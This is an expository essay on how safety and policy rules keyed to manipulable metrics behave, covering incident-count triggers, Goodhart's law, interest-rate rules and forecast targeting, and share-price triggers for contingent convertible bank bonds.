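# When safety rules respond to metrics that the regulated party can change

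## What happens when a rule responds to a number that the rule itself changes

Many safety rules depend on a number. When a regulator wants to limit a danger that nobody can observe directly, it picks a quantity that tends to move with the danger and tightens its requirements when that quantity reaches a set level. Banking rules use capital ratios, and economists have proposed adding share prices. Environmental agencies use exhaust readings. AI developers and some governments now use the amount of computing power that goes into training a model, or the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

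Rules based on a number trade accuracy for convenience. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how laws about new technology fail, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", although some driving above 55 miles per hour is safe and some below it is not. Such rules work badly when somebody gets around the number. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a circle, so the ban did not cover them even though the danger remained.

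A chemical plant illustrates the parts of such a rule. The risk is a serious accident. The metric is the number the rule depends on, here the number of safety incidents the plant logs in a year. The trigger is the value of the metric at which the rule changes what the plant must do. In this example, an inspectorate imposes a strict regime if the plant logs 50 incidents or more. The plant is the regulated party, and its response is whatever it does differently because of the rule.

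The plant controls the count most directly through reporting, since its own staff fill in the log and can leave incidents out. It can also change the count through real behaviour, by running its reactors more slowly, which lowers the risk, or by handing dangerous work to a contractor whose incidents do not count, which only moves the risk elsewhere. Its control is loosest when the number depends on other people's expectations. If the inspectorate used the share price of the plant's owner instead of the incident count, nobody at the plant could set the price directly, but it would still reflect what traders expect the plant and the inspectorate to do next.

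A regulator can sometimes pick a metric that depends less on reporting. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, a study of when American cities should lock down, relies on hospital admissions because the number of confirmed cases depends on how many tests are available.

### A trigger at 50

Suppose the plant is always under either the ordinary rules or the strict regime. An equilibrium is an outcome in which the plant's behaviour under a rule produces a metric that keeps that rule in place. The ordinary rules are an equilibrium if the plant logs fewer than 50 incidents under them, and the strict regime is an equilibrium if the plant logs 50 or more under it.

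| Effect of strictness | Count under ordinary rules | Count under strict regime | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the count below the trigger | 60 | 40 | None |
| Raises the count above the trigger | 40 | 60 | Both regimes |
| Leaves the count above the trigger | 70 | 55 | Strict regime only |

When the strict regime lowers the count from 60 to 40, it removes the reason for applying it. The rule requires the strict regime at 60 and the ordinary regime at 40, but the ordinary regime brings the count back to 60, so neither regime produces a count at which the rule would keep it in place.

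Strictness can also raise the count, for instance because the strict regime requires the plant to log near misses that it used to ignore. The same plant, reporting honestly, then logs 40 incidents under the ordinary regime and 60 under the strict one, and stays in whichever regime it starts in. This is called indeterminacy, because the rule allows several equilibria and last year's regime may decide which one occurs. The ordinary outcome is also hard to leave, because inspectors who see a log of 40 have no reason to demand stricter reporting, and without it they never find the other 20 incidents.

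If the count stays at 50 or more under either regime, the strict regime is the only equilibrium, and the feedback doesn't affect which rules apply.

Economists met the same problem in forecasting. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast invalidates itself by changing what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own effect, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of predictions that alter what they predict, explains the proof with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. A line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. At a trigger, a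 change of one incident switches the whole regime, so the line jumps and may not touch the diagonal.

A gradual rule restores the equilibrium. Suppose strictness s rises linearly from 0 at a count of 30 to 1 at a count of 70, so that s = (m − 30)/40, where m is the count. If strictness lowers the count in proportion, so that m = 60 − 20s, both equations hold at s = 0.5 and m = 50. If strictness raises the count, so that m = 40 + 20s, the only solution is the same.

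The slope matters, though. If strictness instead climbs from 0 to 1 between 45 and 55, there are three equilibria where strictness raises the count, at s = 0, 0.5 and 1. Where strictness lowers the count, s = 0.5 remains the only equilibrium, but an inspectorate that starts at either extreme and adjusts once a year never reaches it and swings between 0 and 1, as it would with a trigger. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a similar theorem for predictive models whose owners keep retraining them on data their predictions have altered. For well-behaved loss functions, retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

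### Cycles

A rule without an equilibrium still produces an outcome each year, but the outcome keeps changing. Thermostats are designed to work this way. Covid-19 lockdowns followed the same pattern because they reduced the infections that had triggered them.

De Martino and Caccioli (2020), in *Epidemic oscillations induced by social network control*, modelled an authority that imposes a lockdown when the infected share of the population exceeds an upper level I₂ and lifts it when the share falls below a lower level I₁. For a swift and severe lockdown, in a population where people can catch the disease again, they found that one full wave lasts about

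T ≈ (1/γ) × ln(I₂/I₁) × R₀/(R₀ − 1),

where 1/γ is the average time for which a person stays infected and R₀ is the number of people whom one case infects at the start. With R₀ at 3, an upper level a hundred times the lower one, and two weeks of infection, a wave takes about three months. Any delay in counting, deciding and enforcing would stretch it further.

Whether the rule produces a cycle depends on where the trigger is set. *Dynamics of SIR model with heterogeneous response to intervention policy* (Rachinskii and Rouf, 2021) analyzes a similar on/off rule. In its numerical example, infections would settle at 2.9% of the population with no intervention and at 1.3% with permanent intervention. If both switching levels lie between those figures, there is no steady state and infections cycle. If the "on" level is above 2.9% and the "off" level is below 1.3%, there are two steady states.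 This resembles the plant whose log grows under strict reporting, but the cause is different. Here intervention still lowers infections, and the gap between the two levels is wide enough that either regime persists once it is in place.

Cycles in different regions can stop happening at the same time. *Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK* simulated lockdowns that began in a region whenever intensive-care occupancy there passed 45 cases per million people. This produced a series of regional waves that gradually shrank and fell out of step.

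All of this assumes that officials keep applying the rule. *COVID-19 Intervention Scenarios for a Long-term Disease Management* points out that policy-makers can hardly switch back and forth often and will probably keep restrictions in place. So a rule with no equilibrium may appear to have settled on strict measures when officials have actually stopped following it.

### When the number is a price

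Market prices respond to a rule before anyone applies it, because traders price in what they expect the regulator to do. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) gives the example of a company board that uses the share price to help decide whether to replace its chief executive. Suppose the board wants to act if the company's underlying value is below 50, and replacing the chief executive adds 20. If traders expect the board to decide correctly, a company worth 40 trades at 60, because the price already includes the gain from the replacement. A healthy company worth 60 also trades at 60, so the board cannot tell from the price which company it has.

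The board can avoid this problem if its own estimate of the underlying value is always off by less than 10. It can then tell a 40 from a 60 and use the price to refine its estimate. Bond and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how precise the decision-maker's information is. With fairly precise information, the decision-maker can carry out the preferred policy, and that is the only equilibrium. With moderately precise information, there are also equilibria in which the decision-maker misreads the market and intervenes too much or too little. With poor information, the preferred policy is not an equilibrium. Their model assumes that the market knows the company perfectly and that no trader deceives anybody, so both the indeterminacy and the failure of the preferred policy arise only because prices anticipate the decision.

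*Market Based Mechanisms* (2021) opens with a case of the same difficulty. A lender ties the size of a rescue loan to the price of a country's bonds, and traders who work out the loan from the bond price will take the loan into account when they bid.

### A simple model of gaming

Gaming a metric means changing it without changing the risk it stands for. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) objects that risk-based AI regulation treats developers as largely passive, but offers no data. Even a very small model shows what an active party would do.

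Let r be the value that an honest measurement would give, and let the party report m = r − g, so that g is the amount of gaming. Each unit off the metric saves the party p, in inspections avoided or production kept. The cost of gaming is g²/2k, which makes small adjustments cheap and large ones expensive. The letter k measures how easily this party can game. The party chooses g to make

pg − g²/2k

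as large as possible. One more unit of gaming brings in p and costs g/k, and the two are equal when

g = kp.

With k = 2 and p = 3, the party lowers its metric by 6 units. If the stakes double, it lowers the metric by 12. Manipulation grows with the stakes even if the party's honesty and skill stay the same. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) derives the same behaviour for agents who raise a score instead of lowering it, as a website's owner does to climb the search rankings.

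Each party here has one best choice, which a well-informed regulator can predict, so gaming can occur without multiple equilibria. In the example of the plant with the stricter log, multiple equilibria arose without gaming. The two can also occur together. Frankel and Kartik show that several self-consistent rules may exist when the agents who are best at gaming tend to have the lowest true quality.

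A regulator that knows k, and knows that it is the same for every plant, can recover r by adding kp to every report. Plants still game the metric, because one that reported honestly would receive the same correction and look more dangerous than it is. Each plant therefore spends kp²/2 on adjustments that don't mislead the regulator.

The correction fails when k varies between plants. With p = 5, a plant with a true value of 60 and k = 1 reports 55, and so does a plant with a true value of 70 and k = 3. A regulator that knows only the average k, which is 2, adds 10 to both reports and estimates 65 for each plant, five too high for the safer one and five too low for the more dangerous one. If the stakes fall to p = 1, the plants report 59 and 67, the regulator adds 2 to each, and both estimates are off by one. The error equals p times the distance of a plant's k from the average.

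A trigger changes the arithmetic a little because the saving, S, comes all at once. A plant with a true value above 50 will game its way under the trigger if the cost is below S, which holds for true values up to 50 + √(2kS). With k = 2 and S = 25, the square root is 10, so every plant between 50 and 60 reports a figure just under 50. A regulator that knows this can lower the trigger to 40. Only plants with a true value below 50 will then game their way under it, so the strict regime applies to exactly the plants the regulator intended, but harmless plants between 40 and 50 must now game to get the treatment they deserve. If k differs between plants, no single trigger separates the harmful plants from the harmless ones. With the trigger at 40, a plant with k = 8 can avoid the strict regime at true values up to 60, while a plant with k = 0.5 falls under it from 45 upwards.

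### Responding less

Since the error grows with the stakes, a regulator can get better information by letting less depend on it, but the regulator then makes less use of what it learns. Frankel and Kartik work out the best compromise for a decision-maker who sees each agent's score x, assigns a treatment y = βx + β₀, and wants y to be as close as possible to the agent's true quality. The weight β also gives agents a reason to game the score, so each agent's score equals true quality plus mβ times the agent's gaming skill, where m is how easy the score is to manipulate in general.

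They give a numerical case in which m is 1 and true quality and gaming skill are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. A naive decision-maker estimates the rule from data that nobody has gamed yet and uses a weight of 1. A more careful one re-estimates each time agents respond, until the weight stops changing at about 0.68. The best weight is lower still, about 0.59.

The average squared error in this example is at best (1 − β)² + β⁴, which is 1.00 for the naive rule, 0.32 at the self-consistent weight and 0.29 at the best weight. The naive rule therefore does no better than ignoring the scores, which also gives 1.00. Most of the improvement comes from noticing that people respond. Deliberately lowering the weight further, to 0.59, removes about 9% of the remaining error. This last step can matter far more for other parameter values. When the best gamers are almost always the lowest-quality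 agents, the self-consistent rule can be nearly worthless while the best rule is nearly perfect.

Setting the weight a little below the self-consistent value of 0.68 is worthwhile because it reduces gaming immediately and makes the scores more informative, while barely worsening the fit, which is at its best at 0.68. But the decision-maker has to commit to the lower weight. Once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits the data would be 0.74, and anyone who is free to reconsider will be tempted to switch to it. A regulator under pressure to act on all available evidence would have trouble keeping the weight low. So would a single bank among many, which loses business if it makes less use of credit scores than its competitors do.

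*Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion about share prices. In some cases, a government does better if it commits to limiting how much it relies on them, because heavy reliance leads traders to bring less useful information into the price.

The assumptions behind this result make it doubtful how far it applies to safety rules. Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, and a trigger is not linear. In their main model, gaming skill differs between agents, gaming produces nothing useful, and the decision-maker cares only about accuracy. If the decision-maker also wants to learn about gaming skill, as a college might want to know how well an applicant can prepare for an exam, the advice can reverse. With m = 1 and no correlation, it reverses once gaming skill makes up more than about 38% of what the decision-maker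 wants to know. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that the result may also reverse when the decision-maker wants to encourage the behaviour that raises the score.

That last exception matters most for safety, because an inspectorate wants the plant to become safer as well as to know how dangerous it is, and lower stakes weaken the plant's reason to fix real problems along with its reason to hide them. But a regulator that also wants to limit the waste from gaming has an extra reason to respond less. Which consideration matters more depends on how much of the plant's response is real improvement and how much is gaming, and the model leaves out real improvement.

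### Varieties of Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. This observation is now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the breakdowns by mechanism. The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the others come from Manheim and Garrabrant's paper.

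| Variety | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high metric also selects for its errors | A team that picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, who may not be the best ones |
| Extremal | The metric reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | The regulator's own intervention changes the link between metric and goal | Many windmills in one area slow the wind on which the builder's forecast relied |
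| Adversarial | Another party with different goals exploits the metric | People in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The regressional variety can occur without anyone behaving badly. If an inspectorate rewards the ten plants with the fewest incidents, some of the ten will have had a lucky year, and their counts will understate their true risk. The formula g = kp describes an adversarial case, in which the party lowers the number directly. Manheim and Garrabrant also class Campbell's law as adversarial. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that heavy use of an indicator for decisions invites people to corrupt it.

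*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes this division, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection is fair for safety rules, because a regulated party can use any of the other mechanisms. It can exploit noise by repeating a test until it gets a lucky result, or push its product into a range where the test no longer tracks the danger. These tactics need different remedies, since more careful averaging helps against lucky results but not against a falsified log.

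Pressure on a metric does not necessarily do harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between metric and goal occur, with frequent large gaps favouring the strong form. A metric that is always a few points too low is therefore a small problem for a regulator, who can add a fixed correction. A metric that is accurate for most parties but very wrong for a few is much worse, especially if the rule rewards whoever has the best number.

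## Monetary policy: Goodhart's law and interest rates that respond to forecasts

Goodhart's law comes from the monetary policy of the 1970s. Economists had found fairly steady statistical relationships between the amount of money in an economy, including bank deposits, and the economy's incomes and prices. If those relationships held, a central bank could steer incomes and prices by controlling the quantity of money. The Bank of England's 1978 lecture *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* describes how British thinking had shifted towards the "monetary aggregates", the various official measures of money.

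By then the relationships had weakened. Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England, gives his own account in *goodharts law* (2018), a text posted on a blog. He had expected some decline after the oil shock, inflation and property crash of 1973–74, but the breakdowns seemed worst in exactly the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. This led him to propose his law, as a humorous aside, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In his words, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for control.

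The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about British universities in 1997. Goodhart's sentence is narrower, because it concerns a relationship between two quantities. Statisticians could still count the money correctly after 1973, but the count had become a poor guide to incomes and prices. Goodhart also claimed only that regularities "tend to" collapse, and his version applies even if nobody cheats.

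The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986) supports Goodhart by reporting that, in each of several developed countries, the measure of money that the central bank targeted related to the economy differently from the measures it didn't target. This suggests that people responded to the targeting. However, if a central bank picks the measure that has tracked the economy best, that measure will track it somewhat less well afterward anyway, because part of its past record was luck. According to Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, the Federal Reserve's chairman told Congress in 1993 that the historical links between money, income and prices had "largely broken down".

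### Why a weak response leaves inflation undetermined

A central bank can also target an interest rate instead of the quantity of money. In 1975, Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace published the classic argument that a fixed interest-rate target leaves inflation indeterminate. The standard remedy is to raise the rate when inflation rises. Cochrane (2011) explains the reasoning with a two-equation model in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*.

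Lenders in this model want a fixed real return r, so the interest rate must equal r plus the inflation they expect next period. The central bank, which wants zero inflation, sets the rate at r plus f times inflation now, where f is the strength of its response. Both can hold only if

expected inflation next period = f × inflation now.

Suppose r is 2%, inflation is 4% and f is 1.5. The bank then sets the rate at 8%, and lenders who want a real return of 2% must expect 6% inflation.

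The equation links one period to the next without fixing where inflation starts.

| Inflation now | Next three periods if f = 0.5 | Next three periods if f = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2% | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 3, 4.5, 6.75 |
| 4% | 2, 1, 0.5 | 6, 9, 13.5 |
| 8% | 4, 2, 1 | 12, 18, 27 |

With f at 0.5, inflation shrinks toward zero from any starting value, so every starting value is admissible. Inflation can also jump later for no reason. If it is 4% now, people must expect 2% next period, and an even chance of 1% or 3% satisfies the equation as well as a certain 2% does. With f at 1.5, inflation moves away from zero without limit unless it starts there, so zero is the only admissible starting value if inflation has to stay bounded. With f at exactly 1, inflation is expected to stay wherever it starts, so the response must exceed one for one to leave only one admissible starting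 value. Economists call this the Taylor principle, after John Taylor, who proposed an interest-rate rule of this kind in 1992.

A strong response works by making all the unwanted paths explode. Most people would instead explain the principle by saying that higher interest rates discourage spending, which cools inflation, but that mechanism is absent here because the real return never changes. Cochrane points out that an f below −1 would do just as well, although it makes inflation swing between ever larger rises and falls in prices.

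In the chemical plant example, a gentle rule gave one equilibrium and a steep rule could give three. The advice is reversed for monetary policy because inflation today depends on what people expect it to be tomorrow. The plant's count depended only on the regime in force at the time, so the rule had no starting value to determine.

### Following other people's forecasts

Interest rates take time to affect prices, so a central bank would like to act before inflation rises. In the late 1980s several Federal Reserve officials proposed watching commodity prices and other market indicators that seemed to change before inflation did. Researchers then tested whether these indicators had predicted inflation in the past.

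Woodford (1994) objected in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy* that such tests can mislead. In his small model, next period's inflation is s + u + ε, where s is an indicator the bank can see, u is the effect of its policy, and ε is unpredictable. The best policy is u = −s, which leaves only ε. A researcher who looks at the data afterwards will find that s does not predict inflation, although the bank would do worse if it ignored s.

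Woodford also distinguished two kinds of indicator. Some reflect the causes of inflation, whether or not anyone has noticed those causes. Others reflect traders' expectations of inflation, so they respond only if traders think the bank will let it happen. Enthusiasts preferred the second kind, but Woodford argued that the first was the better guide.

Private forecasts are the purest example of the second kind. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) studied what happens when a central bank bases policy on these forecasts, whether they come from professional forecasters or from asset prices. Their model has prices that adjust slowly and shocks to supply and demand, but a variation on Woodford's earlier equation is enough to show the problem.

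Suppose that forecasters can see a disturbance s but the bank cannot. The forecast, measured as a distance from the target, is F = s + u, where u is the effect of the bank's policy. The bank needs u = −3 when s is 3, and u = +1 when s is −1. If it got both right, the forecast would be zero both times. But a bank that sees only the forecast would then do the same thing both times, so it cannot get both right. If it responds to a zero forecast by doing nothing, the forecast will be 3 or −1 instead of zero. Successful policy would remove the information the bank needs to choose that policy, so there is no equilibrium. Bernanke and Woodford show that strict targeting of private forecasts typically leads to this result.

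A bank could offset only part of s by responding with u = −kF. The forecast is then s/(1 + k). With k = 4 and s = 3, forecasters publish 0.6 and the bank offsets 2.4 of the 3. The bank can still recover s by multiplying the forecast by 5, but it would then want to offset all 3, which brings back the original problem.

Raising k brings the forecast closer to target but makes the bank's mistakes affect inflation more. If the bank misreads the forecast by 0.1 and nobody foresees the mistake, inflation is off by an extra 0.1k, which is 0.4 when k is 4 and 9.9 when k is 99. At k = 99 the forecast is only 0.03 away from target, so the bank would be reacting mostly to its own reading error. Bernanke and Woodford likewise warn that policies close to strict forecast targeting are likely to have undesirable properties.

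They also find that rules based on forecasts are especially prone to indeterminacy. Cochrane's two equations show how this can happen. If the bank responds to expected inflation instead of current inflation, it sets the interest rate at r plus f times expected inflation. Lenders still require r plus expected inflation. Unless f is exactly 1, both conditions hold only if expected inflation is zero. The forecast is therefore always on target, but neither equation determines current inflation. It could be 5% this year and −3% next year, provided that nobody could have predicted either figure. A stronger response doesn't help in this model, because the forecast to which the bank responds never changes.

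Central bank announcements can also make market prices less informative. Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, consider a central bank that announces its likely future policy and relies on market prices to decide what to announce. Traders who follow the announcements put less weight on what they know themselves, so prices reflect less of that knowledge. Morris and Shin recall that Paul Samuelson compared this circularity to a monkey reacting to its own reflection the first time it sees a mirror.

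### The advice to central banks

Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may contain useful information but that a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy. *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast* (Woolsey 2011) describes how they would combine the two. The bank can put private forecasts of coming economic shocks into its own model. In the example above, this means asking forecasters for s instead of F. The bank's policy changes F but not s, so forecasts of s stay informative however the bank uses them.

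Bernanke and Woodford want private forecasts to end up on target, but they object to a rule that adjusts policy to whatever those forecasts are. They suggest the central bank might explain its policy in public testimony and comment on private forecasts that differ from its own, without having to correct them.

Woolsey doubts that inflation would become indeterminate, and he thinks Bernanke and Woodford assume forecasters who all share one true model and the same true information. If such forecasters existed, he argues, the bank could hire one. Since nobody has the true model, he thinks the bank should adjust its policy somewhat even to private forecasts it considers wrong. His objection limits the advice more than it refutes it. A bank can learn from outside forecasts only if it can estimate, at least roughly, how far they already reflect its own expected actions, and a bank with a poor model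 will estimate this poorly.

Morris and Shin (2005) observe that an omniscient central bank wouldn't face the dilemma, since it could tell the market what it knows and would have nothing to learn in return. Bond and colleagues found that independent information is also valuable to a board that relies on its company's share price. They name Bernanke and Woodford as perhaps the only earlier theorists to mention the problem.

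Several central banks now base policy on their own forecasts. Woodford, in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, lists those of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand. Internal forecasts still leave some difficulties. Some banks have published projections that assume an unchanged interest rate, and Galí notes the criticism that in many models this assumption rules out a unique equilibrium. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), which discusses Bernanke's 2024 review of forecasting at the Bank of England, finds that the Bank's recent inflation forecasts had large errors, although they were still accurate compared with common benchmarks.

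### Cochrane's objection

The Taylor principle depends on the assumption that inflation stays bounded, and Cochrane argues that nothing in economics justifies that assumption. Theory can rule out an explosion in real wealth, because people would spend some of it, but not an explosion in prices alone, and hyperinflations have happened. Without the assumption, all the paths in the right-hand column of the table are equilibria, and a strong response leaves inflation as indeterminate as a weak one.

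One reply is that if inflation left a set range, the central bank would drop its usual rule and, for instance, control the quantity of money directly. Cochrane answers that stopping an inflation is different from making it impossible. If prices rise faster and faster for five years before a reform stops the inflation, the inflation and the reform together form an equilibrium. To exclude that path, the government would have to commit to measures under which markets could not clear, which Cochrane likens to a threat to blow up the economy. Some defenders of such escape clauses deny that the commitment is infeasible and point out that central banks already have emergency powers for "unusual and exigent circumstances".

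Other defenders look at how people form their expectations. Bennett McCallum proposed keeping only those equilibria that people could learn from experience. Mariana García-Schmidt and Michael Woodford, quoted in the blog post *Garcia-Schmidt and Woodford on Neo-Fisherism*, were answering a related claim, that cutting interest rates lowers inflation. They argue that predicting a policy's effect requires a model of how people reason their way to their expectations. On this view, a path may satisfy the equations even though nobody would come to expect it. Cochrane surveyed the earlier proposals, including McCallum's, and found that none succeeded.

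Cochrane seems right that the equations don't exclude the explosive paths. Defenders of the Taylor principle add a claim about beliefs or about government to exclude them, so the principle depends on that claim.

Data on interest rates cannot easily settle the matter. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler found that the Federal Reserve responded to inflation less than one for one until 1980 and more than one for one afterwards, and many economists took this change as the reason American inflation fell. Cochrane replies that if the theory is correct, the explosive paths never occur, so nobody observes how the bank would respond to them. In his model, a fraction ρ of each ordinary policy disturbance remains in the next period, and along the bounded path the interest rate equals r + ρ × inflation. If f is 1.5 and ρ is 0.7, a researcher who compares interest rates with inflation will measure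 a response of 0.7 and may conclude that the bank responds too weakly.

### Where safety rules differ

No single firm controls inflation or the forecasts of it, and nobody in these models tries to mislead the central bank. The problem arises because people's expectations about the economy affect its course. Woodford (2005) contrasts central banking with steering an oil tanker, whose course doesn't depend on its own expectations about where it is heading.

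A plant operator that logs its own incidents knows that the log determines how the inspectorate will treat it, which makes threats more useful than they are in monetary policy. Cochrane notes that an extreme threat can change an opponent's behaviour in a two-player game, but not the behaviour of millions of separate households and firms. A regulator that deals with one company is much closer to the two-player game. Bernanke and Woodford's remedy, however, is less reliable here. A central bank can ask forecasters what shocks they expect because they have little reason to misstate them, whereas a company that expects stricter rules if it reports a high risk has a direct reason to report a low one.

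## Bank bonds that convert to shares when the share price falls

A share price is one of the few measures of a bank's health that the bank does not calculate itself. Several economists have proposed using it as the trigger for a kind of bond. The bank borrows money and pays interest as usual, but if its share price falls to a set level, the bond turns into newly issued shares and the bank no longer owes the debt. Economists call this contingent capital, and the bonds are usually called CoCos, short for contingent convertibles. The economist Mark Flannery first proposed them in 2005, and more proposals followed the financial crisis of 2008.

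These bonds are meant to strengthen a bank when it finds it hardest to raise money. Investors hesitate to buy new shares in a weak bank because much of what they put in only makes its existing debts safer. Conversion needs no new investors. It raises no cash, but the bank stops paying interest on the bonds and can lose more before it fails. The former bondholders also bear losses that taxpayers might otherwise have covered. Many supporters also wanted conversion to create so many new shares that the original owners would lose heavily, which would give managers a reason to avoid excessive risk.

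### Why reformers preferred a share price

American regulators already had triggers based on accounts. A 1991 law requires them to restrict a bank, and eventually to close it, as its capital (the book value of its assets minus its debts) falls below set ratios. Prescott (2011), in *Contingent Capital*, notes that losses in the crisis were high despite this law. The deposit insurance fund's losses, excluding Washington Mutual, were about 24% of the failed banks' assets. Regulators closed Washington Mutual because it ran short of cash, though it still counted as well capitalized on 25 September 2008.

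Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2015), in *A Reexamination of Contingent Convertibles with Stock Price Triggers*, cite Andrew Haldane's comparison of large banks before and after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. The banks that later collapsed or needed public help had almost the same average regulatory capital ratio as the others, and shortly before Lehman failed their ratio was higher. Measured by share prices, their capital had fallen far below the others' well before the failure. This is good evidence that accounts lagged behind share prices, but averages for two groups sorted by outcome don't show how many healthy banks would also have set off a share-price trigger.

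Letting regulators or managers decide when to convert the bonds looked no better than tying conversion to a number. Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, explain that political pressure and fear of a false alarm could stop a regulator from acting in time, while managers might hold out for a recovery or a bailout. They also explain why the trigger should use the share price and not the price of the bank's ordinary bonds. The convertible bonds absorb losses first, so the price of the ordinary bonds might not fall until it was too late for conversion to help.

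### Two prices or none

Suppose a bank owes 90 in senior debt, which it must repay first, and 6 on a convertible bond. It has one share. All its debts fall due today, and everyone knows that its assets are worth A. The bond converts into n new shares if the share price is 5 or less. The share is worth

A − 96 without conversion, and (A − 90)/(1 + n) with it.

When n = 2 and A = 103, two share prices are consistent with the contract. If traders expect no conversion, they pay 7 for the share, which is above the trigger, so the bond doesn't convert. If they expect conversion, they divide the 13 that remains after the senior debt among three shares and pay 4.33 for each, which is below the trigger, so the bond converts.

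With n = 0.5 and A = 100, neither converting nor not converting is consistent with the share price it produces. If the bonds don't convert, a share is worth 4, which is low enough to require conversion, but if they do convert, a share is worth 6.67, which is too high to allow it.

Only one value of n avoids both problems.

| New shares | No conversion is consistent if | Conversion is consistent if | Result |
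|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | A is above 101 | A is 105 or less | Two prices when A is above 101 and up to 105 |
| n = 0.5 | A is above 101 | A is 97.5 or less | No price when A is above 97.5 and up to 101 |
| n = 1.2 | A is above 101 | A is 101 or less | Always exactly one price |

The bondholders give up 6, which is exactly what 1.2 new shares are worth at the trigger price of 5, so conversion leaves the share price unchanged. If they receive more shares, conversion itself pushes the price below the trigger, so the condition for converting is met, much as strict reporting produced its own justification at the chemical plant. If they receive fewer, conversion pushes the price back above the trigger, and the condition no longer holds.

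### The condition for a single price and what it costs

Sundaresan and Wang prove that a bond with a market trigger has a unique equilibrium only if the new shares, valued at the trigger price, are worth exactly as much as the unconverted bond. In their 2010 version, this must hold at every moment when conversion could happen. The published article, *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015), describes the requirement as no expected transfer of value at conversion.

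When a bond converts into a fixed number of shares, conversion at the trigger price may transfer no value on the day the bond falls due but still transfer value earlier. Sundaresan and Wang give an example of a bank with one share and a convertible bond of 10 that becomes two new shares at a trigger price of 5. Two shares at that price are worth 10, so conversion on the last day transfers no value. One period earlier, the bank's assets are worth 100, and by the end they will be worth 80, 100 or 120 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The bond is worth only 5.83 because the bondholders may not get their full 10. The senior debt is worth 87.50, which leaves 6.67 for the share. But if the bond converts at once, three shares divide 12.50 and each is worth 4.17. Two prices are again possible, because 6.67 is above the trigger and 4.17 is below it. The right number of new shares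 one period before the end would be 1.166 instead of 2, and no practical contract can list the right number for every date and every state of the bank.

The condition also protects the owners from any penalty. With n = 1.2 and A = 99, conversion raises the share price from 3 to 4.09, while the bondholders receive shares worth 4.91 instead of their 6. The owners therefore gain even when managers have led the bank into trouble. To penalize the owners, the contract must give the bondholders more than 1.2 shares at the trigger, but then two share prices are possible again.

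Prescott considers this a smaller loss than many supporters of the bonds do. In earlier work with David Marshall, he found that the most effective way to discourage excessive risk was to reduce the owners' gains when a bank did extremely well, because very high returns are more likely to come from excessive risk. He values the bonds mainly for rebuilding a bank's capital.

The transfer of value also gives both sides a motive to manipulate the price. With n = 2 and A = 103, conversion moves 2.67 from the owners to the bondholders, so owners want to hold the price above 5 and bondholders want to drive it down. Sundaresan and Wang describe how bondholders could do this by selling borrowed shares and later returning the shares they receive in the conversion. They cite a 1994–95 fight over options that paid out if the price of certain Venezuelan bonds rose high enough. The fund that held the options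 bought the bonds to push the price up, the investment bank that had sold the options tried to keep it down, and about 20% of the outstanding bonds changed hands.

Driving the share price down is gaming, because the price falls while the assets are still worth 103. Unlike a falsified incident log, which stays false, a share price of 4.33 becomes correct once the bond has converted. The manipulators therefore only have to persuade other traders to expect conversion, and don't have to keep up a deception afterwards.

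### Changing the contract

One of several solutions Prescott reviews is to issue more shares the further the price has fallen. In the example with assets of A, it would work to convert the bond into n = 8.5/p − 0.5 shares, where p is the share price. That gives 1.2 shares at a price of 5, 2.33 at 3 and 8 at 1. With assets of 100, the only consistent positive price is 3, compared with 4 if the bond did not convert, so the owners lose something. But the rule must not wipe out the owners entirely. If the bondholders got everything at a price of zero, that price would be consistent with any asset value.

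A regulator could also ban trading in the range of prices that causes the trouble. With n = 2, a ban on prices above 3.67 and up to 5 would rule out conversion whenever assets exceed 101. But to choose that range, the regulator would need to know how far conversion lowers the share price, and this changes with the state of the economy.

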